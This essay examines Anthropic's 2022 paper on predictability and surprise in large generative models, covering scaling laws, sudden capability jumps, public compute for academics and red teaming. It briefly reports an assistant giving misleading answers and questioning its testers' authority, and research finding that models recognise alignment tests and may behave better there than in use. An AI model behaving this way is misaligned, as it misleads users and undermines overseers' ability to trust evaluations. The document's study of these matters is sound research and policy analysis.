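# The policy recommendations of Anthropic's 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models"

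## The paper's argument and the evidence behind it

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, is an AI policy paper from Anthropic, an American company that builds large language models and researches their safety. It is about large generative models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which developers train on very broad data to produce text or other content. Ganguli and colleagues argue that these models are unusual because developers can forecast fairly well how much better a bigger model will be on average, but not which particular things it will be able to do, what people will ask of it or what it will answer. They expected the predictable improvement to attract money and speed up deployment, and the unpredictability to make harm hard to anticipate. They ended with five recommendations for governments, companies, funders and researchers.

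The preprint, published on 15 February 2022, lists thirty authors, but Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote it. Clark developed the argument about incentives and policy, Ganguli ran the experiments, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised on the framing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had previously covered neural networks as a reporter at Bloomberg and then been policy director at OpenAI. In June 2022 the paper appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, with light revisions, such as calling the combination it describes "paradoxical" instead of "unusual". In September Anthropic published a two-page policy memo, also titled *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which reduced the argument to four charts and a bulleted list.

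Ganguli and colleagues wrote for policymakers who want to regulate AI, technologists who care about policy, and academics who want to study or build large models. Other researchers had already made the individual points, and they described their own contribution as putting those points together and drawing out the implications.

### Smooth improvement on average

The predictable half of the thesis rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Its loss is the average penalty for putting too little probability on the token that actually follows, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found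 that the loss followed a power law. For a model with N parameters and ample data,

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95. In other words, a model twice the size has a loss about 5% lower, whatever size one starts from. Halving the loss by this route would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. That is a poor rate of return, but a very steady one, and the steadiness is what matters for the policy argument.

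Similar curves hold for training data and for compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The quantities have to grow together. Ganguli and colleagues compare them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the yield. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the top of the range they tested, though they noted that the improvement must level off before the loss reaches zero. Five of the ten people who wrote that 2020 paper, including Kaplan and Amodei, were also among the thirty who wrote the 2022 paper.

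The thesis also depends on a link between lower loss and useful ability. Ganguli and colleagues are more cautious here, writing that lower loss "tends to correlate loosely" with better performance on many tasks. To show how a developer might use that correlation, they ran a small experiment on film recommendations. Their dataset, MovieLens 1M, holds a million ratings, on a scale from one to five, that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. They held back 10,000 of the ratings and had language models of increasing size predict them. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed up to 500 films with that person's scores, and ended just before the score for a new film. To get the predicted rating, the researchers averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The models had no special training for the task.

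Random guessing on this test gives a typical error (the root mean square) of 1.91 points. Predicting each film's average rating for every viewer gives 0.98, and the best specialised system of the time achieved 0.82. The language models' error fell smoothly with size, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest, so a large enough general text model did beat the simple film-average baseline. But Ganguli and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that reaching 0.82 would take 800 trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as in the 52-billion-parameter model they used elsewhere in the paper.

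They found that number hard to believe and concluded that language models were unlikely to serve as commercial recommenders this way for several years. Such a forecast is still useful because it can keep a developer from making a poor investment. They also noted that a model trained for the task might have produced a more encouraging forecast. But a trend fitted to models of up to about 50 billion parameters is weak evidence for any claim about models four orders of magnitude larger.

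Developers still rely on loss, the measure that the 2022 paper treats as predictable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal record and proposed perplexity, which is the same measurement in another form, as a common yardstick for safety standards across companies. From that record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a slope seven times as steep. Anyone outside the company who had extended the old trend would have been badly wrong, but the change of pace does not refute scaling laws, which relate loss to resources and not to dates. Scaling laws also don't cover improvements in method or data, which move the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress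 is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025 and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times.

The link between loss and ability has weakened more. Developers now follow pretraining with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, and this stage isn't reflected in the loss figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he says that anyone considering a limit based on loss should bear in mind that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o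 and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

### Sudden gains on single tasks

The paper's case for surprise begins with what Ganguli and colleagues call abrupt specific capability scaling, a sharp rise in performance on one task after little or no progress at smaller model sizes. They use weather to explain how this can happen while overall performance improves smoothly. A forecaster can be confident about the average temperature in July but quite unsure about next Tuesday's, because daily temperatures vary far more than seasonal averages.

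A model can go from very poor to perfect at three-digit addition without visibly departing from the scaling law. Suppose that one token in a million in the test data is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss over all the data would then fall by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on a chart.

Three-digit addition is the paper's best example of an ability that improves abruptly with model size. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got such sums right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had good reason to expect that larger ones couldn't do it either.

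The other two examples are less clear-cut. Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. But the full model is more than 40 times larger than those versions, so the comparison doesn't show how abruptly scores rose. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. That increase is sharp compared with the small gains at lower sizes, but it is not obviously surprising that a model twice the size succeeds about twice as often. Researchers later disputed whether such jumps are real or result from how people score the tasks.

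If these sudden jumps in ability are real, they matter for safety. Arithmetic is harmless, but a dangerous ability could presumably appear the same way, in the large model that a company releases but not in the small ones that researchers can afford to study. Tests on the small models would then make the large one seem safer than it is.

### Open-ended inputs and outputs

A second source of surprise would remain even if every jump were predictable. Large generative models accept almost any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 to tell stories. With the right inputs, players could steer the game to any topic they liked, which in effect gave them back-door access to the full abilities of GPT-3.

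Their main experiment on this point asked a language model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They chose this task because they thought language models should never be used for it and developers would be unlikely to test for it. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had gathered records on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Ganguli and colleagues took a short description of each defendant from an earlier study with human subjects. It gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, with race either stated or left out. They put 50 examples with known outcomes into the prompt, added a new defendant, and asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years.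 They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, and stating race in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy. To measure bias, the paper compared how often Black and white defendants were false positives, meaning people predicted to reoffend who did not. COMPAS makes this error 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left race out and 2.21, higher than COMPAS's, when the prompt stated it.

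Ganguli and colleagues note in a footnote that, in absolute terms, the language model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups: 30% against 45% for Black defendants, and 12.6% against 24% for white defendants. The language model's two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, so one of the printed figures is probably a mistake. Since the model made fewer of these errors but was slightly less accurate overall, it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend.

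The paper notes that no single algorithm can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. On another measure, the ratio of accuracy between Black and white defendants, it found no clear trend with model size. It also cautions that crime datasets of this kind contain measurement errors and biases, which make them a poor guide to real courts. COMPAS is also a weak benchmark, since people with little or no experience of criminal justice do about as well from the same description. Accuracy rose gradually in this experiment, so it is not an example of a sudden jump. The experiment does show that a general text model, given 50 examples, came within three points of a specialised product and was biased in the same direction, though nobody had set out to build a model that would do this.

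A model's outputs are also hard to predict, even when the request is clear. Ganguli and colleagues asked an Anthropic AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems, and got the facts wrong about both IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority.

To measure how one such harm varied with model size, Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 openings of text from the internet, half of them toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), and had each model continue every opening 25 times. An automatic detector scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. After allowing for the toxicity of the opening, they found that toxicity increased steadily with model size. DeepMind's researchers had seen a very similar trend in Gopher. The increase was a few hundredths of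 a point on the detector's scale. Ganguli and colleagues conceded that they did not know how readers would perceive a difference that small, and that such detectors can be biased against some minority groups. The result is also a slightly awkward example of surprise, because the rise was smooth. It better supports a warning that making a model larger can increase a harm while lowering the average loss.

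### From evidence to policy

Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers have incentives to release a product even when they cannot foresee what it will do, and so would not hold it back out of caution.

The economic incentive comes from the scaling laws. In most research, an institution doesn't know in advance how much it will spend or what it will get. With a scaling law, a developer can calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss and, if a valuable task improves in step with the loss, what the investment might return. The developer only needs to predict the average improvement. A search company, for example, can invest in a model knowing that it will improve search overall, without knowing which queries it will improve. The surprises aren't part of this calculation, so they do little to discourage the investment.

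Institutions also have scientific and prestige motives for building large models. Researchers need large models to study what such models could do in medicine, education or law, and to test new algorithms. A large model brings publicity to the institution that built it, helps it recruit, and can appeal to a government's national pride.

But developers of large models also faced several barriers. Two were scarce engineering talent and cost. GPT-3 took an estimated several million dollars to train, whereas about a decade earlier a graduate student had trained AlexNet, then among the larger AI models, on one desktop machine for a few thousand. These two barriers affect who builds large models (by 2022 mostly companies, with universities falling behind) far more than whether the models are safe. Developers also lacked robust solutions to safety problems such as invented facts and sexist or racist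 output. There were no standards for safe deployment, so each developer had to make up its own rules, which Ganguli and colleagues likened to "building the plane as it is taking off".

Ganguli and colleagues drew up a timeline of language models on the scale of GPT-3 as evidence that the incentives to develop and release them outweighed the barriers. Nine such models followed GPT-3 between its announcement in May 2020 and January 2022, from developers in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain. They also pointed to harm that had already happened. Tay had generated hateful language after a release without proper scrutiny, and other researchers had shown that language models could reproduce private information from their training data and help with disinformation campaigns. The timeline is good evidence that large models were spreading but weaker evidence of why, because Ganguli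 and colleagues inferred the motives from the announcements and offered no inside account of any company's decision. In the conference version, they acknowledged that their list of motives and barriers was incomplete and perhaps obvious. The policy recommendations depend only on the weaker claim that developers would keep releasing these models before anyone knew what they could do.

### The five recommendations

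Ganguli and colleagues attached to each recommendation an "implementation path", a paragraph on who should act and how, often with examples of work already under way. In the order of the paper, they are:

- **Compute for academia.** Governments should give academic researchers free or heavily subsidised compute, so that people outside the companies can examine large models.
- **Red teaming.** Developers should deliberately try to make their own models fail or cause harm, and should publish how they went about it.
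- **Governance.** Companies should try out forms of oversight that give outsiders a say in deployment, while governments support monitoring and auditing and explore both voluntary rules and binding ones.
- **Evaluation tools.** Funders, companies and independent research groups should invest in better tests of what models can do, above all in tools that search for abilities nobody yet knows about.
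- **Abrupt jumps.** Researchers should study systematically how often sudden gains occur, on which tasks and why, and whether anything gives warning of them.

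## Computing power for academic researchers

Ganguli and colleagues' first recommendation was public computing power for universities. Companies build and deploy most large generative models, so academics and governments know less about how the models behave and are less able to study their problems. Universities and public agencies would also need money to hire and keep technical staff who could otherwise work in industry.

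### The gap between companies and universities

In early 2022, the largest language models that anyone could download for free had 6 to 20 billion parameters, while companies had announced models with 100 to 530 billion. Academics could use some of these larger models, but usually only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the company's machines. The company controls access and can charge for it.

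Danny Hernandez, one of the paper's core researchers, compared the compute used by academic and industrial projects since 1960. He used a list of training runs that he and Amodei had published at OpenAI in 2018, plus newer entries from other researchers. The largest experiments had come to use over 300,000 times as much compute as those of a decade earlier, doubling every six or seven months. The compute used by academic projects also grew exponentially but fell behind, and academia's share of the most compute-intensive results dropped steeply. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) told a Senate committee that academia had run most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, and that industry now ran the vast majority.

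Ganguli and colleagues labelled each run academic or industrial mainly by where its first author worked. If the first author worked for both a university and a company, they counted the run as industrial, because in their experience people with access to both kinds of compute prefer the company's. This rule is reasonable for finding out whose hardware researchers use, but less fair as a measure of who does the research, since it counts a professor with a part-time company job entirely as industry.

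Another bias has the opposite effect, and probably makes industry's lead look smaller than it was. The data leave out models that companies use in search engines, recommendation systems and self-driving cars, because Ganguli and colleagues had no estimates of those models' compute. They warn readers to interpret the data carefully, but it seems unlikely that either bias could have produced a trend this large.

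### Different questions and the price of a collider

A gap in compute matters for policy only if academics would use compute for work that companies don't do. Ganguli and colleagues expected they would, because academics are more likely to pursue knowledge than profit and universities have a wider range of expertise. They gave no evidence for this, though Clark later offered the Senate a plausible example. A medical model that works well in one hospital can do very badly in another with different imaging equipment and patients. A nearby university is well placed to find such failures, which a company with customers everywhere may never look for.

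Ganguli and colleagues compared the cost of training AI models with the cost of large facilities in physics and astronomy. Training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. The Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build, the ITER fusion reactor would cost an estimated $10 billion to $15 billion, and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, about $1 billion. They concluded that governments had already funded academic facilities on the scale needed to train models well beyond the frontier.

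The comparison makes AI look a bit cheaper than it is, because it sets the price of one training run against the price of a whole facility. An AI facility costs far more than one run. A few months later, Anthropic itself estimated that a suitable cluster would cost $4 billion for three years, which is close to the price of the collider. AI hardware also dates quickly. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI and an advocate of public compute, argued against building a dedicated supercomputer centre, saying it would be obsolete within a few years.

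Nor did the price of a single run stay low. Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, gave a House committee Anthropic's estimates of what it had cost to train a frontier system:

| Period | Cost of one frontier system |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million to $5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million to $100 million |

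A single university could fund a system at pre-2020 prices through ordinary grants. Clark thought a billion-dollar system was possible in late 2025 or later. The argument from physics still holds in that governments do pay billions for scientific instruments, but by 2024 large models were no longer cheap by comparison.

The paper's proposed remedy was a national research cloud, which would give academics free or heavily subsidised time on shared computers. Compute Canada already offered one. In France, the BigScience project was training large models on a supercomputer that the government partly subsidised. In the United States, a task force was considering what became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

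### Risk and corporate control

Ganguli and colleagues addressed two objections in footnotes. One was that giving more people substantial compute could make AI development riskier, particularly because more developers would have to coordinate. They conceded this but thought the extra risk was small, because commercial incentives were already increasing the number of developers and academics have much less reason to put their models on the market.

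Giving academics more computing power is a good answer to the fear of a commercial race, but it does little about misuse. Even without a commercial motive, an academic who publishes a model's parameters for other scientists to study also makes them available to people who might misuse them. And if "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" is right about unpredictability, the academic won't know everything the model can do.

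The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit organisation in Oxford, used the 2022 paper's thesis this way in its response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), which asked for comments on the plans for NAIRR. GovAI cited the paper four times, once for the compute gap and three times for the difficulty of predicting what a model can do. It proposed stricter reviews for projects that use more compute. A small project would sign a code of conduct, while a large one might have to undergo an outside audit or red teaming. Anthropic's response also asked for a tougher review of the most compute-intensive projects. That condition makes the case for giving academics more compute much stronger than it is in the footnote.

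The other objection was that public compute might strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Ganguli and colleagues cited a critique by AI Now, a research institute at New York University. They did not choose between government computers and commercial clouds, and left governments to work out the long-term effects of empowering particular providers.

AI Now and the research institute Data & Society responded jointly to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). They argued that for years to come nobody could build computing on the necessary scale without the big technology companies, so the government would have to rent it from them. A programme meant to open up AI research would then pay the dominant companies, keep researchers dependent on their software and make their power harder to check through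 regulation. The two organisations advised the government to drop the shared infrastructure and spend the money on scholarships, research into the social effects of AI, and giving the communities most harmed by these systems a say in their design.

They also claimed that company money had already pulled university computer science towards questions that need huge amounts of data and compute. This challenges Ganguli and colleagues' assumption that academics would ask different questions. A department that has spent ten years pursuing scale may use public compute to repeat what companies did a few years earlier.

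The paper left the matter to governments, which was not much of a reply. Anthropic had already taken a side in its own 2021 response, which recommended renting from commercial cloud providers, alongside existing Department of Energy supercomputers, rather than building a new government cloud. It preferred commercial clouds because they were available immediately and its engineers found them easier to use. But AI Now's alternative would also leave a gap. Lawyers and historians can document the harm that a deployed model does, but if some abilities appear only in the largest models, somebody outside the companies has to be able to run large models to find those abilities before deployment.

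### What Anthropic asked the government for

Anthropic was lobbying the NAIRR Task Force for public compute before it published the paper, so neither the Task Force nor Anthropic's plan for it can be a result of the paper. Congress ordered a study of NAIRR in a 2020 law, and the Task Force began work in June 2021, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads the programme. Anthropic first wrote to the Task Force on 30 September 2021, more than four months before the preprint appeared. That letter already contained its main request, for the equivalent of 100,000 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. It also suggested reserving about 30% of capacity for ten or fewer very large projects.

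Anthropic cited Canada as evidence of academic demand for compute. Canada's national platform had 2,610 GPUs in 2021 and could grant researchers only 22% of the GPUs they requested, rising to 24% in 2022, so having a national research cloud is not enough to meet demand. Anthropic also reported that it had several GPUs for each researcher, while some academic laboratories had several researchers for each GPU.

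The second letter, of 29 June 2022, did use the paper. Anthropic reprinted the graph of rising compute and falling academic share, and also priced the 100,000 GPUs at about $4 billion over three years. The cluster would supply 2.6 billion GPU-hours at $1.52 each if every chip ran continuously, but an hour of use would cost $2.17 if the chips were busy 70% of the time.

Anthropic wanted roughly 30% of the proposed computing capacity for academics, or 30,000 GPUs, to go to industrial-scale projects. Split among ten projects, that would give each 3,000 GPUs, about three times as many as Meta had used for a large language model it had just released. For comparison, Anthropic noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together made over $124 billion in capital investments in 2021, though this figure includes offices and warehouses.

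At least two organisations, Anthropic and GovAI, gave the Task Force evidence from the paper. This shows that the paper was used, but it is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic published the paper and the Task Force's interim report had already described the growing divide between universities and companies before either organisation wrote.

Clark made even less use of the paper's compute argument when he spoke to the Senate in September 2022. He cited OpenAI for the 300,000-fold rise in compute, but cited the paper to show that models sometimes have abilities their developers did not anticipate, such as the basic programming that outside users discovered in GPT-3. He strongly supported NAIRR but expected industry to keep defining the frontier. He thought academics needed enough compute to work close to that frontier, along with testbeds (shared tests, data and facilities for evaluating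 models), so that they could check the safety of the newest systems.

### Studying the companies' own models

Academics do not always need to train a model to study one. GovAI estimated in its 2022 response that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute. The researchers had probably sent fewer than 10,000 short prompts, which would have cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices. GovAI therefore wanted NAIRR to run an API through which researchers could spend their compute allowance on models from companies, universities and government agencies. It expected such access to become more important as companies grew less willing to let people download their models, but thought that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step.

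Clark addressed the House in February 2024 on why anyone should spend $4 billion when a $24 study can find a serious fault in GPT-3. He regarded access to company models as necessary but not sufficient, and gave reasons from Anthropic's experience of offering it. Each query costs the company money, and other companies may not be willing to pay. Training outside researchers to get the most from a model takes staff time. The company also has to choose whose research to support. Anthropic favoured work on safety because it knew that field, but Clark said he didn't know whether this was the best use of its models.

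Public money could cover the queries and the training fairly easily. Choosing who gets access is the more serious problem, and Clark understated it. He attributed it to limited knowledge, but a company that chooses who may examine its product also has a conflict of interest, because it can turn down the people most likely to embarrass it. Clark proposed that NAIRR bring scientists together to decide which projects most needed frontier models, and then negotiate access with the companies. He also wanted NAIRR to have enough computing power of its own to host openly available models and assess their safety independently.

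### NAIRR from pilot to permanent programme

The Task Force published its final report in January 2023. It recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion over six years (McKenzie 2024, *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*). That is about $430 million a year, a third of the annual amount Anthropic proposed. An executive order in October 2023 required NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. NSF launched this much smaller program in January 2024, using existing agency resources and in-kind contributions from companies and charities.

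The National Science Foundation lists what each partner promised. NVIDIA offered $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. At Anthropic's price of $1.52 per GPU-hour, this $44 million of computing would run Anthropic's proposed cluster for 12 days. Another partner gave a million GPU-hours, enough to run the same cluster for 10 hours. Anthropic gave 10 researchers working on climate change access to its model Claude. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impact, which is closer to what Ganguli and colleagues had in mind.

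Besides these donations, the pilot let researchers apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers, including Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, although Summit was due to close less than halfway through the two years. AI Now was therefore partly right. The programme relies on the big companies, particularly NVIDIA, but it included publicly run machines from the start.

In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre. The pilot had by then supported over 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will coordinate the contributors, run the website through which researchers apply, and train users. NSF did not announce a budget or a new cluster. The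 pilot had been set to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, so making it permanent is an achievement, especially at an agency that had been cancelling research grants in large numbers since April 2025.

Whether NAIRR has done what the paper wanted depends on the measure of success. At a House hearing in February 2024, an NSF official told Congress to judge the pilot by how many underserved researchers it reached and how varied their projects were. By that standard, 800 projects is a good result. In its 2021 letter, Anthropic had suggested a different test, which was whether academics could build models with as much compute and data as industry uses. The pilot's resources were far too small for that. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 of NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs by the end of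 2024, three and a half times as many chips as Anthropic had proposed for the whole American research community. Clark valued Meta's GPUs at $10.5 billion.

Congress has considered putting NAIRR into law through the CREATE AI Act, which Anthropic endorsed. The latest version, drafted in June, is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). It would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR if the director judges the pilot a success, but it authorises no money. NSF would have to seek in-kind contributions and could charge fees, provided that it kept a free tier whose size would depend partly on what Congress appropriates. If the bill passed in this form, the amount of computing available to academics would depend on later budgets and on what agencies and companies were willing to contribute.

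## Red teaming, evaluation tools and research on sudden jumps

Outsiders with enough computing power can run a large model, but they still have to know what to look for. Ganguli and colleagues therefore also recommended attacking models before release, testing them more broadly, and finding out why some abilities appear suddenly.

### Attacking models before release

Red teaming comes from computer security, where companies have people try to break into their systems before criminals do. Ganguli and colleagues wanted AI developers to test models with both fixed sets of adversarial inputs and ongoing conversations with people. They also wanted developers to plan how to change a model in response to what they find, and to publish their techniques, data and policy choices. The paper also suggested "bug bounties" (prizes for anyone who can show a repeatable way of breaking a system), a commercial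 market in red teaming, and automated attacks to supplement the human ones.

Anthropic did much of this itself within months. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it say something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

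- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to write replies that such a scorer rates highly.

The main finding was that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no difference to the other three versions. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack at any size, though it tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

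The RLHF result is weaker than it sounds. The trend appears in the automatic harmlessness scores but not in the workers' ratings, which had no clear relation to model size. The researchers had also trained the RLHF models to do well on this kind of automatic score.

A less prominent result better supports the 2022 recommendation. In Anthropic's earlier work with fixed tests, the prompt with good examples made models noticeably less toxic, but against live attackers the prompted model did no better than the plain one. Anyone relying on the fixed tests alone would have overrated the prompt as a safety measure, so it was sensible to ask for both kinds of testing.

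The study also met the request to publish the findings and act on them. Anthropic released the attacks with its instructions and statistical methods. Nearly half, 17,739, targeted a single model, because the researchers used them to train the scorer behind the two safer versions. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they had decided largely on their own to release the data, and that someone could use it to train a more harmful model. They also warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such results private, since the results can be offensive or embarrassing.

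Red teaming has since become a normal part of releasing a major model, and large developers usually describe it in the reports they publish with the model. It also has its own research literature. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026), a paper on judging harmfulness in red teaming, cites HarmBench, a standard framework for comparing automated attacks, and a 2023 brief on the practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

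In 2022, Anthropic had three reviewers reread 1,000 of its red-teaming conversations and judge whether each attack had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. A company that reports a low rate of successful attacks therefore tells the public little unless it also explains how it judged success.

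The most serious criticism of red teaming is that a team finds only what it thinks to try. Anthropic's models were trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers saw no attempt among the 38,961 attacks to obtain a harmful program. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the data. Red teaming can prove that a fault exists, but a team that finds none may not have tried the right attacks.

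### Tests for known and unknown abilities

Most evaluations are fixed tests. Someone chooses an ability to measure, writes the questions and decides which answers are correct. Ganguli and colleagues praised BIG-bench, a very broad, crowdsourced collection of over 200 such tests, but fixed tests can only measure abilities that somebody has already thought of. They therefore particularly wanted tools that would search for new abilities, for example by trying many different prompts.

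A search tool has to invent tasks, try them on a model and recognise success. This is feasible for offensive language because one model can write provocations and an automatic detector can flag the bad replies. Researchers had done this by early 2022. There is no ready-made detector for an ability that nobody has named, which is probably one reason developers and researchers have since put most of their effort into larger and harder fixed tests.

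METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of its full title.

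One of METR's open-ended tasks was to design a new evaluation, which is close to what a search tool would need to do. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Designing a useful evaluation is a stricter standard than finding one unexpected ability, but the result suggests that people still have to do most of the design work.

Automated search has made more progress in checking the tests themselves. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than in actual use. Fixed tests can also overstate a known ability. METR found that software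 maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular automated coding test.

### Are the sudden jumps real?

Ganguli and colleagues recommended a systematic study of abrupt jumps. At the time, they had only an impression that these occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They suggested studying them through mechanistic interpretability, among other methods, which is the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally.

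Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a typical chart, performance stays close to random guessing until the model reaches a certain size, then rises well above that level. They cited the Anthropic paper for the claim that nobody can predict performance on such tasks ahead of time.

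An instructive case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters, so even the people who knew GPT-3 best had misjudged why it failed.

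In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose that a sum has a four-digit answer, that a model gets each digit right with probability p, and that mistakes in different digits are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^4. With invented figures for three models:

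| Model | Each digit right | All four digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 55% | 9% |
| Large | 95% | 81% |

The middle column rises fairly steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. The last column closely resembles GPT-3's results on three-digit addition only because the figures were chosen to match them. The example proves that all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that such scoring caused the jump in GPT-3's results.

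Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their emergent tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer was already rising with model size while their accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model does not have to get a string of digits right. The rise in probability also did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

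Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This refutes the claim that every jump is a mirage, although a single problem is little evidence of how common real thresholds are. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. On some tasks, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't. The average over many runs can then rise gradually, but a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once cannot be sure from that average whether the model will learn the task.

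If most jumps did come from the scoring, though, developers could get early warning by giving credit for partial success, which would answer one of the paper's questions. The case for giving academics more compute would also be slightly weaker, because researchers could learn more about large models from small ones than the paper suggests.

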